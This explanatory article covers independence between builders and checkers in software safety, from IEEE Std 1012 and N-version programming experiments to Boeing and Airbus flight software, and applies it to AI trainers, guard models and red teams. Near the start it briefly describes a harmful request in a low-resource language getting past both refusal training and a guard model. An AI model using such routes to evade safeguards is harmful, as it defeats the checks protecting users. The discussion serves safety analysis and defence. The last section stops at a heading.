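# Organizational independence of AI safeguard developers, model trainers and red teams

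## Why organizations separate builders from checkers

In safety engineering, organizational independence means that the people who check a system or build its backup do not answer to the people who built the system. Navies, space agencies and nuclear operators have long practiced some form of it because people are bad at noticing their own mistakes. Companies that develop large AI models also face the question of whether to separate the staff who build a system from those who check it or build its backup.

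At an AI company, model trainers pretrain the model on very large amounts of text, then fine-tune it with further examples to adjust its behavior. Safeguard developers build measures of any kind to stop the model from causing harm. Red teams deliberately attack the model and its safeguards to find weaknesses before others do.

A user might ask a chatbot how to make a poisonous gas from cleaning products. The model usually declines because the model trainers have trained it on many such requests paired with refusals. Refusal training is itself a safeguard, though here the model trainers carry it out. Safeguard developers add a guard model, a separate AI model that classifies requests and answers as allowed or not and blocks those that are not. Before release, a red team spends some weeks trying to get the instructions past both. A harmful answer then reaches the user only if the model gives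 it, the guard model fails to block it, and the red team missed the gap.

Suppose all three groups worked mostly in English, and the request arrives in Icelandic. The model was trained on few Icelandic refusals, and it answers. The guard model, which safeguard developers trained on the same English examples, lets the answer through. Nobody on the red team tried Icelandic. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats two or more protections at once. Adding a protection helps only if it catches cases the others miss. A second copy of the same guard model would not help here, because it would pass the same answer. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) make this point about software in general in *Modelling software design diversity*. Copying a program also copies its design faults, so all the copies fail on the same input.

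### Three kinds of independence

The usual remedy is independent verification and validation (IV&V), in which a body technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer checks the software. Verification checks whether the software matches its specification, and validation checks whether it does the job its users need. The standard reference is Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) Std 1012, whose 2004 edition sets out the three kinds of independence in an annex (IEEE, 2005).

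Technical independence requires checkers who took no part in development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own test tools. When a separate tool would be too expensive, as with a compiler or a large simulator, they can share the developers' tool after testing it for errors that could hide errors in the software. A red team for the chatbot would meet this condition if it wrote its own attacks instead of using the model trainers' test set, and scored the answers by its own method.

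Checkers have managerial independence when they belong to a separate organization, choose what to examine, how and when, and send their findings to the developers and the program's management at the same time, without needing the developers' approval. *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a National Academies Press report on the Space Shuttle's software, gives the example of the safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center, which had managerial independence from the Shuttle program because it reported to the center's director, who was outside the program.

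The same office lacked financial independence because part of its money came from the Shuttle Program Office. Financial independence requires someone outside the development organization to control the checkers' budget. Otherwise, developers who are running late can spend the money on their own problems and leave the checking unfinished. The committee judged that the U.S. Navy's Trident submarine program met all three conditions, with one naval laboratory writing the software and a different one checking it.

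Most arrangements fall somewhere in between, and IEEE graded the five most common.

| Arrangement | Who checks | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organization | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate organization that reports to the lead contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organization that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
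| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably people outside the project | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, who sit in on the project's reviews and check that it follows procedure | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

A safeguard team or red team employed by the company that trains the model falls in the "internal" row at best. IEEE gives a reason for each weakness in that row. In-house checkers may share the assumptions that led the developers to miss an error, their colleagues may press them to be lenient, and the development group controls their budget. The Shuttle committee added corporate culture as a reason, since people in the same company tend to leave out the same things.

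Hiring an outside firm does not by itself make the checkers independent. IEEE treats the modified arrangement as technically and financially independent so long as the checkers have a separate budget. The Shuttle committee was stricter about a very similar arrangement. It considered checkers who take direction and money from the organization that also directs the developers to have only "some measure" of technical and managerial independence, through their contracts.

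U.S. Air Force representatives told the committee that the farther checkers were from the daily work, the longer their findings took to reach the developers. They also reported that the mere presence of a capable outside team made developers take more care. In-house checkers already know the system, which saves time and money.

The current edition of the standard is IEEE (2025), and the threefold division is still in use. NASA's *SWE-141*, a requirement in the agency's software engineering handbook, applies this division to the agency's most important projects and bars any checker that is part of a company associated with the developer.

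### Separate teams and independent failures

Technical, managerial and financial independence are all facts about people, tools, reporting lines and budgets, and an outsider with an organization chart and the accounts could confirm most of them. Whether two protections fail on different cases is a fact about how the protections behave, and somebody has to measure it. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, wrote for the British nuclear industry, which was considering reactor protection systems that consisted entirely of software. They coined the term "diversity-seeking decision" for what a manager controls, such as giving two versions of a program to two separate teams. What the manager wants is failure diversity, a low chance that both versions fail on the same case, and that shows only afterward. Some developers, they recall,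 had held that separately built programs would obviously fail independently, until theory and experiment proved them wrong. (In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson's of 1986, separately written programs failed together far more often than chance would allow.)

The theory rests on the observation that some cases are hard for everybody, which Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee put into mathematical form in 1985. Their difficulty function gives, for each case, the probability that a team of a given kind gets it wrong. If two teams never communicate, then for any one case, a failure by the first team carries no information about the second. But in operation nobody knows in advance which case will come up. If the first team's program fails, the case was probably a hard one, so the second program is more likely to fail too. Failures would be independent only if every case were equally difficult.

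Two programs can fail together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and colleagues give a toy example with five possible inputs and four possible programs, in which a program picked at random fails with probability 0.0058. Two such programs would fail together with probability 0.0000336 if their failures were independent. The actual probability is 0.0037, about 110 times as high. The researchers warn that two programs that each fail once in a thousand uses cannot be assumed to fail together only once in a million.

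Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a preprint by a computer scientist at Keele University and the University of Liverpool, carries the argument over from two versions of one program to a builder and a checker. For a case x, let b(x) be the probability that the builder lets a flaw in, and t(x) the probability that the checker misses the flaw if it is there. Write E for the average over all cases, weighted by how often each comes up. The probability that a flaw escapes both is

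P(escape) = E[b × t] = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The product E[b] × E[t] is the rate at which both would fail if the builder and checker failed independently. The covariance, Cov(b, t), corrects that estimate. It is positive when cases that are hard for the builder are also hard for the checker, zero when the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated, and negative when the checker does best where the builder does worst. The formula assumes that the two do not influence each other on any given case. A reviewer who reads the builder's verdict before forming a view breaks that assumption and loses some independence.

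Suppose 90% of harmful requests to the chatbot are easy cases, such as blunt questions in English. The model answers 1% of these (b = 0.01), and the guard model misses 5% of the harmful answers (t = 0.05). The other 10% are hard cases, where the model answers 20% of the time (b = 0.20) and the guard model misses 60% of the harmful answers (t = 0.60). Averaged over all cases, b is 0.029 and t is 0.105, and their product is about 0.00305. The true escape rate is 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.01245, roughly 4.1 times that product.

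The model answers 290 of every 10,000 requests, and about 125 of those answers get past the guard model. If the two models failed independently, about 30 would get past. Of the roughly 125 that do, 120 come from the 1,000 hard requests.

Ghanem calls this factor of 4.1 the coincident-failure ratio. It is the rate at which builder and checker fail together, divided by the rate expected if they failed independently. A ratio of 1 means independence, and a higher ratio means that the two share weaknesses. The ratio also equals the checker's miss rate on the builder's own flaws divided by its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere, which may be the more useful reading for a company. In the example, the guard model misses 43% of harmful answers from this particular model but 10.5% of those from elsewhere. A safeguard team could report the 10.5% in good faith and greatly underestimate how often the guard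 fails in the product.

Two other guard models, also invented, have exactly the same average miss rate and very different results.

| Guard model | Misses, easy cases | Misses, hard cases | Average miss rate | Escapes per 10,000 requests | Coincident-failure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak where the model is weak | 5% | 60% | 10.5% | about 125 | 4.1 |
| Equally good everywhere | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% | about 30 | 1.0 |
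| Strong where the model is weak | 11% | 6% | 10.5% | about 22 | 0.7 |

The last row has fewer escapes than it would if the two teams' misses were independent, which is possible in theory when a manager deliberately has two teams use different methods. If the safeguard developers in the first row halved the misses on easy cases, the guard model's average miss rate would drop from 10.5% to 8.25%, but escapes would fall only from about 125 to about 122.

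Littlewood and Strigini discuss a design much like a chatbot with a guard model, in which one program does the work and a checker approves or rejects its output. Because the two programs do quite different jobs, joint mistakes look easier to avoid than with two versions of the same program. The designer can also make the checker stricter and accept more false alarms. Both points favor guard models, but a guard model trained on the same examples as the model it guards may lose much of that advantage.

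Ghanem reports no new experiment and calls it a hypothesis that AI systems with shared origins fail together across building, defending and attacking. Narrower measurements are consistent with this. Goel and colleagues (2025), whom he cites, found that the mistakes of different language models overlap more as the models become more capable. He also describes how a company could find its own ratio by collecting cases with known flaws, some from the builder and some from elsewhere, and comparing the checker's miss rates on the two sets. He recommends doing this separately for each type of flaw, because a checker can be independent of a builder on one type and not on another, and repeating it whenever either side changes its model. The reliability of the result depends on the quality of the cases, which the company would have to keep secret and renew.

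Until somebody does that work, separate teams are only indirect evidence of independent failures. Two organizations can be technically, managerially and financially independent in the sense of IEEE Std 1012, Ghanem points out, and still license the same AI model and inherit its blind spots. His own list of what AI roles can have in common has six entries, mostly to do with data, models and methods. At a company with people in all three roles, five things can tie separate teams together:

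- Models and tools: the guard model may descend from the very model it guards, or two teams may rely on the same testing software.
- Data: model trainers and safeguard developers may draw on one collection of harmful requests, with the same gaps in it.
- Staff: people who move from one team to another bring their assumptions along.
- Contractors: one outside firm may write training examples for the model trainers and attacks for the red team.
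- Incentives: a release date, or a bonus that depends on it, can press on builders and checkers alike.

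## Programming teams kept apart: experiments from 1975 to 2026

When Eckhardt and Lee published their theory in 1985, programmers had deliberately kept teams apart for ten years. In early 1975 Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), began work on what he first called redundant programming and soon renamed N-version programming. In this method, several teams separately write the same program from one specification. The versions run side by side, and a voting program compares their outputs and acts on the majority answer. Engineers already protected hardware this way, since two working computers can outvote a third that has failed.

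Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, traced the idea back to 1834. Dionysius Lardner wrote in the Edinburgh Review that year that the surest check on a calculation was to give it to separate computers, who were then people, and that the check was even better if they used different methods. The UCLA group began with a similar conjecture, that keeping programmers apart would greatly reduce the chance of identical faults in two versions of a program. Over five experiments they worked out what this required in practice.

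### The UCLA isolation rules

Avizienis used the term "fault leak" for any path by which one team's mistake or assumption could reach another. He counted casual conversations, emails, flaws in a shared manual or course, and faults in a shared compiler (the tool that turns a programmer's text into machine instructions).

Every team starts from the same specification. An omission or ambiguity in it can lead separate teams to the same fault, so Avizienis wanted it complete and unambiguous. He also wanted it to leave out advice on method, because ordinary specifications tend to include hints about how to solve the problem, and teams that follow the same hint write similar programs.

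Programming teams are not allowed to communicate with one another. Each deals only with a coordinating team, which prepares the final specification and the test data, teaches the teams the rules and sends them any information they need. A team that finds the specification unclear sends the coordinators a question in a standard written format. The coordinators evaluate it, consulting experts if necessary, and send the answer either to that team or to all the teams. They also hold formal reviews, keep the teams' work synchronized and run the acceptance tests on every version.

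The coordinators keep every message. If two versions turn out to have related faults, investigators can search the messages for a leak and add a rule against any kind that nobody had foreseen. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) gives an example from the UCLA experiment, in which six teams each wrote an automatic landing program for an airliner in a different programming language. Of 93 faults, two were shared between versions and came from the specification. The causes were illegible text and a failure to act on a change to the specification, and the researchers changed their procedure to prevent both.

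A ban on talking cannot stop two teams from making the same mistake because they learned from the same textbook. Avizienis therefore let the specification require differences between the teams, in six respects:

- the training, experience and location of the programmers
- the algorithms and data structures
- the software development method
- the programming language
- the programming tools
- the testing methods and tools

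If teams use different compilers, for instance, a bug in one compiler cannot affect both teams' programs. Teams can also be required to work from specifications written in different languages. In one experiment, the UCLA researchers wrote the same requirements in a formal algebraic language, a semi-formal design language and English, and obtained 18 versions of an airport scheduling program.

The teams remain isolated after release. When a related fault is found in two versions, separate maintenance teams repair them without contacting each other. Avizienis did not recommend this approach for every program. When a specification is very detailed or obviously simple, the versions have little room to differ, and he thought the money might be better spent on testing one program thoroughly or proving it correct.

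### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The UCLA conjecture included no number, but an experiment can check the stronger assumption that separate versions fail independently. John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven graduate and senior undergraduate students at the two universities each wrote a version of the same program in Pascal without communicating with one another.

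The program decides whether to launch an interceptor missile based on a set of up to 100 radar points. It checks 15 conditions, most of them geometric (for example, whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius), and combines the results according to rules supplied with the input. It produces 241 true-or-false values, one of which is the launch decision. Any wrong value counted as a failure.

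The students tested their own programs first. Each version then had to pass 200 randomly generated acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson later explained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they gave every version a different set because one common set would have filtered out the faults that several versions shared. They kept the number of tests low for a similar reason. Afterward they ran all 27 versions on one million cases, drawn to match what people at Boeing considered realistic use. Six versions never failed. The average version failed on 0.07% of the cases and the worst on 0.9%.

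The test of independence starts from these individual failure rates. If the versions fail independently, the probability that a case defeats none of them, P₀, is the product of their success rates. The probability that a case defeats exactly one version, P₁, takes one such product for each version, with that version's failure rate in place of its success rate, and adds them up. What remains is the probability that two or more fail together:

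P(two or more) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

Multiplying this by one million gives the expected number of joint failures. According to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code, 127 were expected and 1,255 were observed. If failures were independent, the standard deviation would be about 11, so the observed count is about 100 standard deviations above the expected one. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

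The two universities are about 3,000 miles apart, and some of the programmers did not know of one another, yet all the correlated failures involved versions from both places. One Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience made faults that coincided with those of a Virginia student who had none. Many of the faults that caused joint failures looked unrelated, and some were in entirely different parts of the programs, but the same awkward input exposed them.

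Voting still cut the average failure rate about 17-fold in Knight and Leveson's figures, from 0.0007 for one version to 0.00004 for a group of three. If three programs with the average single-version failure rate had failed independently, at least two would have failed together in only about 1.5 of every million cases, rather than the actual 40 or so.

### The dispute over isolation

Avizienis objected that Knight and Leveson had not studied N-version programming. He wrote that their paper did not document the isolation rules or the protocol for communication between teams, which he regarded as the marks of quality in the method, and that their specification lacked the method's essential features. In his view, the results reflected a casual programming process and "classroom programmers." His former students and colleagues added that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that a six-page specification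 left little room for diversity, compared with 64 pages in the landing experiment.

Knight and Leveson replied that their communication protocol was identical to UCLA's, that the 1986 paper described both the protocol and the isolation, and that they had enforced isolation in the same way, with the added separation of 3,000 miles. They said their specification was short because they had removed everything about method, as Avizienis recommended. UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms, and the UCLA researchers had noticed that programmers tended to follow its figures from top to bottom. The UCLA versions also had to produce the same intermediate results so that the voting program could compare them. Knight and Leveson concluded that the UCLA versions differed mainly in syntax.

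The UCLA group also claimed different results, because identical faults were rare in their six versions. They found one pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance and another among the five found in later testing. But counting identical faults does not test independence, because the voting program compares outputs, and two quite different faults can produce wrong outputs on the same input, as the launch interceptor programs had shown. Knight and Leveson found no evidence in the published UCLA papers that anyone had run the statistical test.

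The most useful independent evidence came from NASA, which had commissioned 20 versions of an inertial guidance program from four universities, using a method close to UCLA's. A group led by Eckhardt, which included a former student of Avizienis who had criticized the 1986 experiment, ran the statistical test on these versions and also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently. Better isolation rules might have reduced the overlap in the launch interceptor programs, but the NASA result makes it hard to argue that the lack of such rules caused it.

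Avizienis had a stronger case on the overall quality of the process. Bishop describes a later experiment by the University of Iowa and the avionics firm Rockwell, which used the UCLA protocol as revised after the landing program. After two rounds of acceptance testing, the versions had about 0.05 faults per thousand lines, compared with about 3 in Knight and Leveson's, and none of the remaining faults came from the specification. Bishop also counts fewer similar faults in the experiments that followed the protocol: two among the six UCLA versions and two among the twelve from Iowa, compared with eight among Knight and Leveson's 27. Six versions form only 15 pairs in which a fault could recur, while 27 form 351, so this comparison favors the smaller experiments. The Iowa experiment also had much more extensive acceptance tests, so the improvement cannot be attributed to isolation alone.

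Bishop found a different reason for caution about the 1986 result in the task itself. Many of the launch conditions are true if any group of radar points meets them, so a program that misjudges one group still gives the right answer whenever another group meets the condition. The error shows only on inputs where no other group does, and because all versions receive the same inputs, their errors show together. Bishop estimates that this masking can make joint failures ten to a hundred times as frequent as they would be if the versions failed independently, even if the underlying errors are unrelated, and suggests that the launch interceptor task may be close to a worst case. The NASA program had little scope for such masking, but its versions still failed together.

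Knight and Leveson had claimed less than their critics supposed. They limited their conclusion to the one program they studied. They warned against relying on N-version programming for the extreme reliability that U.S. regulators require of critical aircraft systems, in practice no more than one failure in a billion hours, but they did not tell engineers to abandon the method.

### Coding agents in place of students

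N-version programming stayed confined to a few safety-critical fields because five versions cost about five times as much as one. Language models that write programs have made extra versions cheap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), a June preprint from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and the Université de Montréal, repeats the 1986 experiment with AI systems in place of the students.

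A coding agent combines a language model with a harness, the software that lets the model read and write files, run programs and correct its own work. The researchers used five harnesses (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with a total of 23 models, and asked each model for a version in Pascal, Python and Rust, making 69 configurations. Every agent received the original launch interceptor specification, word for word, with 15 worked examples and a standard function for comparing numbers. As in 1986, each program had to pass 200 tests before running on a million cases. Forty-eight passed the tests. Of the 21 rejected, 12 had not produced a program in the required form, five crashed and four gave wrong answers.

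The 48 programs were generally good, and 27 of them never failed in a million cases. The others did not fail independently. If they had, two or more programs would have been expected to fail together in 115.36 cases. The researchers observed 429 such cases, about 29 standard deviations more than expected (z = 29.20).

Joint failures were 3.7 times the expected number, compared with ten times in 1986, but one very bad program distorts the comparison. It failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures in the pool. A program that fails so often will fail alongside others by chance, and about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures involve it. When the researchers analyzed each language separately, the excess ranged from about 17 times in Python to 155 times in Pascal.

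Programs from separate vendors still often failed on the same cases. Ron and colleagues compared every pair of programs in which both had failed at least once. Of the 52 pairs built with the same harness, 34 (65%) failed on exactly the same cases, as did 87 of the 158 pairs (55%) built with different harnesses. Changing the programming language made no more difference, as 81 of the 146 pairs (55%) written in different languages failed identically.

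In their summary, the researchers attribute many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, and their detailed analysis shows that the hard parts mattered far more. Most of the faulty programs went wrong on two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Take points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), which lie almost in a straight line. The smallest circle containing them has a radius of 5. Many programs instead calculated the circle passing through all three points, which has a radius of 13, and so would wrongly report that the points do not fit in a circle of radius 6. The specification is clear on this point, and the agents made a natural mistake in geometry. Two other conditions were ambiguous because the specification does not say which of two ways to measure an angle applies.

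The agents could not have influenced one another by talking, but Ron and colleagues list shared training text and overlapping model families among the factors that could make the programs less independent. These resemble the "common flaws in training or in manuals" on Avizienis's list of fault leaks. The experiment also covered only one task, which Bishop considered a possible worst case, with a single attempt per configuration.

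Voting again reduced failures. The researchers formed all 17,296 groups of three from the 48 programs and found a mean of 130.99 failures per million cases, against 387.44 for single programs. Both medians are zero, so the gain comes entirely from the minority of programs that fail. The worst program failed 10,469 times, but two other programs can easily outvote it, and no group of three failed more than 419 times.

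That maximum, 419, is also the number of joint failures the researchers found within each of the three languages. The 5,452 groups that failed at all did so about 416 times each on average, so nearly all of them must have contained two or three programs with the same fault, which the vote did not correct.

### The second preprint

In a July 2026 preprint, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues studied the same question with a much wider set of tasks. They had 12 language models solve 224 programming contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 more. They then compared programs in pairs, rather than counting joint failures across the whole pool, and checked whether each pair shared more failures than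 expected by chance. For example, two programs that each fail 2 tests out of 10 would share 0.4 failures on average by chance.

Nogueira and colleagues' results agree with those of Ron and colleagues. Failures overlapped significantly more than independence predicts in 65.9% of pairs on ordinary inputs, and in 71.78% on inputs at the limits of what a problem allows, such as the largest permitted size. The method treats all tests as equally hard, which Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge is not true, so some of the overlap comes from hard tests rather than a peculiarity that two models share. The distinction hardly matters to anyone relying on a vote, because shared failures make the vote fail whatever their cause.

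Nogueira and colleagues then measured the gain from voting. On average, a single program solved its problem completely 88% of the time, a group of three 90% and a group of five 91%. The groups of three achieved 43% of the gain that independent failures would have given. The figure was 27% for groups drawn from one model and 44% for groups that mixed models. Prompting for unconventional solutions had almost no effect.

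Manual inspection also showed that the same mistake could make programs fail in different ways. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 distinct patterns. Most of these patterns arose because the programs relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged in it.

Ron and colleagues consider N-version programming with coding agents a useful engineering strategy, while Nogueira and colleagues advise developers to test the strongest single model first, because no combination of models beat it. OpenAI's GPT-OSS alone solved 98% of the problems for which its programs passed the basic tests, and the best pairing reached 97%. Much of the disagreement comes from the baseline, because Ron and colleagues compare a vote with the average program. In their data too, voting would not have helped a developer who had picked one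 of the 27 programs without failures, which included all the accepted programs from Codex. A developer who cannot tell in advance which program is best has more reason to vote. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models available, and either result may change with stronger ones.

### What separate versions gain

Four of the experiments allow a comparison between one version and a vote of three.

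| Experiment | Accepted versions | Improvement from a vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, 1986 | 27 | about 17 times fewer failures |
| NASA and four universities | 20 | 4 times fewer, or 30 |
| University of Iowa and Rockwell | 12 | about 13 times fewer |
| Ron and colleagues, 2026 | 48 | about 3 times fewer |

One of the two figures for NASA, 4, comes from Bishop, who describes the estimate as statistically unbiased. The other comes from Knight and Leveson's reply, which cites failure rates of 0.006 and 0.0002 from a report that was then unpublished. The NASA groups also varied widely around these averages. Depending on the operating mode, 60% to 80% of the groups avoided every failure, while about a tenth improved by 20% or less.

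Bishop explains why separate versions help most when each team has already done its work well. Let p be the probability that a version has no faults, and assume pessimistically that all faulty versions share the same ones. A group of three gives correct answers throughout if at least two are free of faults, which has probability p²(3 − 2p). At p = 0.5 this is also 0.5, so three versions are no better than one. At p = 0.9 the risk is about a third of a single version's, and at p = 0.99 about a thirtieth.

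A pair in which either program can stop the system does better on the same assumptions, because it is dangerous only if both programs are faulty. That happens 25% of the time with p = 0.5 and 1% of the time with p = 0.9. A chatbot and its guard model form such a pair.

In every experiment that measured both, separately written versions failed together less often than an average single version failed, but more often than they would have if their failures were independent. It is harder to say how much of that benefit comes from isolation, because none of the experiments included a comparison group of programmers who were free to talk. They therefore measure the combined benefit of having several versions and keeping their authors apart. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between the figures of 0.27 and 0.44 in Nogueira and colleagues' data. The programs in both kinds of group were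 written without contact, and only the mixed groups' authors differed in origin.

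## The Boeing 777 and the cost of keeping teams from talking

Boeing planned to use the method from the experiments on the 777, with three separate teams writing the flight-control software. Partway through development, it dropped the plan and had one team write one program. The 777 entered passenger service in June 1995. Boeing later wrote that it had changed the plan because teams that cannot talk freely may build a less dependable system.

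The 777 was Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, meaning that electrical signals, rather than steel cables, carry the pilot's commands to the movable surfaces on the wings and tail. Three primary flight computers, built by GEC-Avionics of London, calculate how far each surface should move, and the aircraft uses the majority's result when they disagree. Each contains about 132,000 lines of code in the programming language Ada, according to Norris (1995), in *Boeing's Seventh Wonder*. Littlewood and colleagues point out that the billion-hour requirement applies to both the 777 and Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners.

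### Three teams become one

The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995), published the week the 777 entered service, described separate teams as standard practice. A source close to GEC-Avionics told the newspaper that the three teams kept asking Boeing to clarify its specification, which slowed the work, and that Boeing finally chose to have a single team write the program for all three computers.

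Yeh (1998), a Boeing engineer, gave the company's explanation three years later in *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers*. According to the summary of his argument in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013), separately written programs are effective only if the teams are strictly isolated, but strict isolation impedes communication within the project and so makes the whole system less dependable.

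The newspaper reported that the questions took too much time, while Boeing's explanation was that the software would suffer if teams could not communicate freely. Neither account is disinterested or complete. The newspaper relied on an unnamed source, and Boeing declined its interview requests. In a book review on a University of Bielefeld website, the reviewer accuses the reporter of refusing for years to cover Boeing in a balanced way. Yeh was defending his employer's decision after the fact.

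Both reasons may have applied, since the project was badly short of time. Boeing received the final version of the main flight-control software in April 1995, 11 months late and four weeks before it delivered the first airplane. Jim Treacy, an avionics expert at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told The Seattle Times that manufacturers treat the certification date as the one thing they cannot move. Still, he and a colleague considered the changes to Boeing's development plan reasonable.

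The argument about communication has independent support. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) attributes most errors in aircraft software to incorrect requirements. Isolated teams all inherit these errors, and a team is more likely to find them if it can easily question the people who wrote the requirements.

The 777 had many such errors. In *Software Development for the Boeing 777*, Ron Pehrson, who managed embedded software engineering at Boeing's commercial airplane group, writes that the specifications for the airplane's 79 computer systems ran from about 100 pages to more than 10,000. He calls them the basis of an "ongoing dialog" with the suppliers. Boeing also kept a database of over 40,000 data items that the systems exchanged. In the first two months, analysis of the database found more than 50,000 discrepancies, such as a data item defined one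 way by the system that sent it and another way by the system that used it. Two months of intensive work reduced them to 3,000. These figures cover the whole airplane, and Pehrson does not discuss the three GEC teams.

Isolating teams also went against how Boeing ran the project. Norris reports that the company had adopted a "working together" philosophy, with up to 238 teams designing and building at once, and gave engineers from four airlines full access to its designers. A rule against talking would have been hard to justify there and especially hard to enforce.

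One fault from the test flights shows how hard it is to judge afterward whether using three programming teams would have helped. On several early flights, signals from the rudder indicated that it had moved about 2 degrees farther than the flight computers had commanded, and the computers shut down all rudder control. According to a source on the program, the programmers had not anticipated how much the tail flexes when the rudder moves. The fix was to accept a wider range of signals. If the original range came from Boeing's specification, all three teams would have used it. If GEC's programmers chose it themselves, three teams might have chosen different ranges, and two computers could have outvoted one that was too strict.

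### What Boeing kept

In *Re: Ada / Boeing 777*, a message to an online discussion group, Garlington (1996), a Lockheed engineer, recalled from conference talks that Boeing compiled the same source program with three different compilers for three different processors. This removed the shared compiler, one of Avizienis's fault leaks, and also protected the computers against a fault in one processor design. A mistake in the Ada program itself would still affect all three computers at once.

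For that situation Boeing relied on a different kind of backup. The pilots can switch off all three flight computers, and their commands then go directly to the units that drive the control surfaces. According to FlightGlobal, there are four of these units and they are mainly analog. If they fail too, a mechanical link still moves part of the tail and two panels on the wings. The backup does not run the flight computers' program, and it does much less than they do, so it has fewer places for a mistake. But it depends on the pilots recognizing that something is wrong.

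Separate teams would also have left other common causes of failure in place. In August 2005 a 777 flying from Australia to Malaysia on autopilot suffered a serious upset. Johnson and Holloway report that Australian investigators found it happened because software in the unit that measures the airplane's motion accepted readings from an accelerometer already known to be faulty and passed the results to the flight computers and the autopilot. Three separately written flight programs would have received the same bad data.

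A single team wrote the program, but other people checked the work. Rushby explains that DO-178B, the 1992 guidelines for aircraft software, set 66 objectives for the most critical programs and called for people independent of the developers to carry out some of them. Still, shortly before the 777 entered service, a British magazine reported that leading European experts on software safety wanted a detailed review of the program.

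### Airbus's separate teams

Airbus kept separate teams for its flight-control software. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by the Airbus engineers Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, names two requirements for the flight-control system: safety, meaning it must not send out erroneous signals, and availability, meaning it must keep working. A university teaching summary, *The Airbus Flight Control System Architecture*, describes five computers, any one of which can run the control software. Each computer monitors itself. In designs of this kind, two channels calculate the same command, and if they disagree, the computer drops out and another takes over. Different teams write the software for each channel, in different programming languages.

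The primary and secondary computers also use processors from different manufacturers and are programmed in different languages. The secondary computers' software is simpler because it provides only the critical functions.

Boeing and Airbus have more in common than the dispute over teams suggests. Both use a simpler backup that works differently from the main system, and both use more than one kind of processor. Only Airbus has its main software written more than once.

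Their safety records do not show which choice was better. Rushby wrote in 2011, before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, that nobody had attributed any crash in passenger service to a software error. That record covers both the single program and the separate ones, so it gives no basis for comparing them.

### How a shared influence adds to joint failure

Salako and Strigini, of City University London, analyze the question mathematically, starting from Eckhardt and Lee's theory, in which isolated teams fail together because some cases are hard for everyone. They think perfect isolation is unlikely in practice, if only because a correction to the specification goes to all the teams.

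In this analysis, a common influence is any event or circumstance that affects both teams and could have been different, such as an error in the specification, the choice of test cases or a change in the budget. Schooling that both teams share is not a common influence if it is a fixed fact about them. It makes certain cases harder for both teams, which the older theory already allows for.

Take a single case that the software may have to handle. Let a be the probability that team A's program gets it wrong, given how the influence turned out, and let b be the same for team B. Once the influence is settled, the teams make their mistakes separately, so both fail with probability a × b. Averaging over all the ways the influence could have turned out gives

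P(both fail on this case) = E[a × b] = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b)

Ghanem's formula for a builder and a checker has the same form, but it averages over cases instead of possible histories of the project. Averaging over both gives a joint failure rate that is the sum of the product of the two teams' average failure rates, the covariance that arises because some cases are hard for both, and the average covariance that the shared influence adds.

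If this last covariance is positive and team A's program fails on some case, the failure is evidence that the influence had a bad effect this time. Perhaps both teams received the same misleading clarification.

### Separate draws

Salako and Strigini prove that when the two development processes are identical, giving each team its own draw of the influence never makes the expected reliability worse than subjecting both teams to the same draw. The processes are identical if the teams are equally likely to make each mistake, whatever the influence does, so a and b are always equal. If both teams share one draw, they fail together with probability E[a²], which equals E[a]² plus the variance of a. If each team gets a separate draw with the same odds, the probability is E[a]², which is never higher because a variance is never negative.

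In an invented example, a passage in the specification about landing in a crosswind is unclear, and an engineer explains it to both teams. A good explanation leaves each team with a probability of 0.01 of getting the case wrong, and a misleading one leaves each with 0.09. Both kinds are equally likely, so each team fails with probability 0.05 on average. The probability that both fail is

½ × 0.01² + ½ × 0.09² = 0.0041

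If two engineers, each just as likely to mislead, explain the passage to different teams, the probability that both teams are misled is 0.05² = 0.0025. Neither team has become better at its job; the only change is that one bad explanation can no longer mislead both.

One example in the paper is the choice of test cases. If two teams test their programs on the same randomly chosen inputs, both may miss the same fault. Giving each team its own set, chosen by the same method, tests each program just as well and makes a shared miss less likely. Similarly, choosing a compiler separately for each version is better, on average, than choosing one for both. The same reasoning fits Boeing's decision to keep three compilers after it had given up on having three separate programs.

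### Unlike teams and shared deadlines

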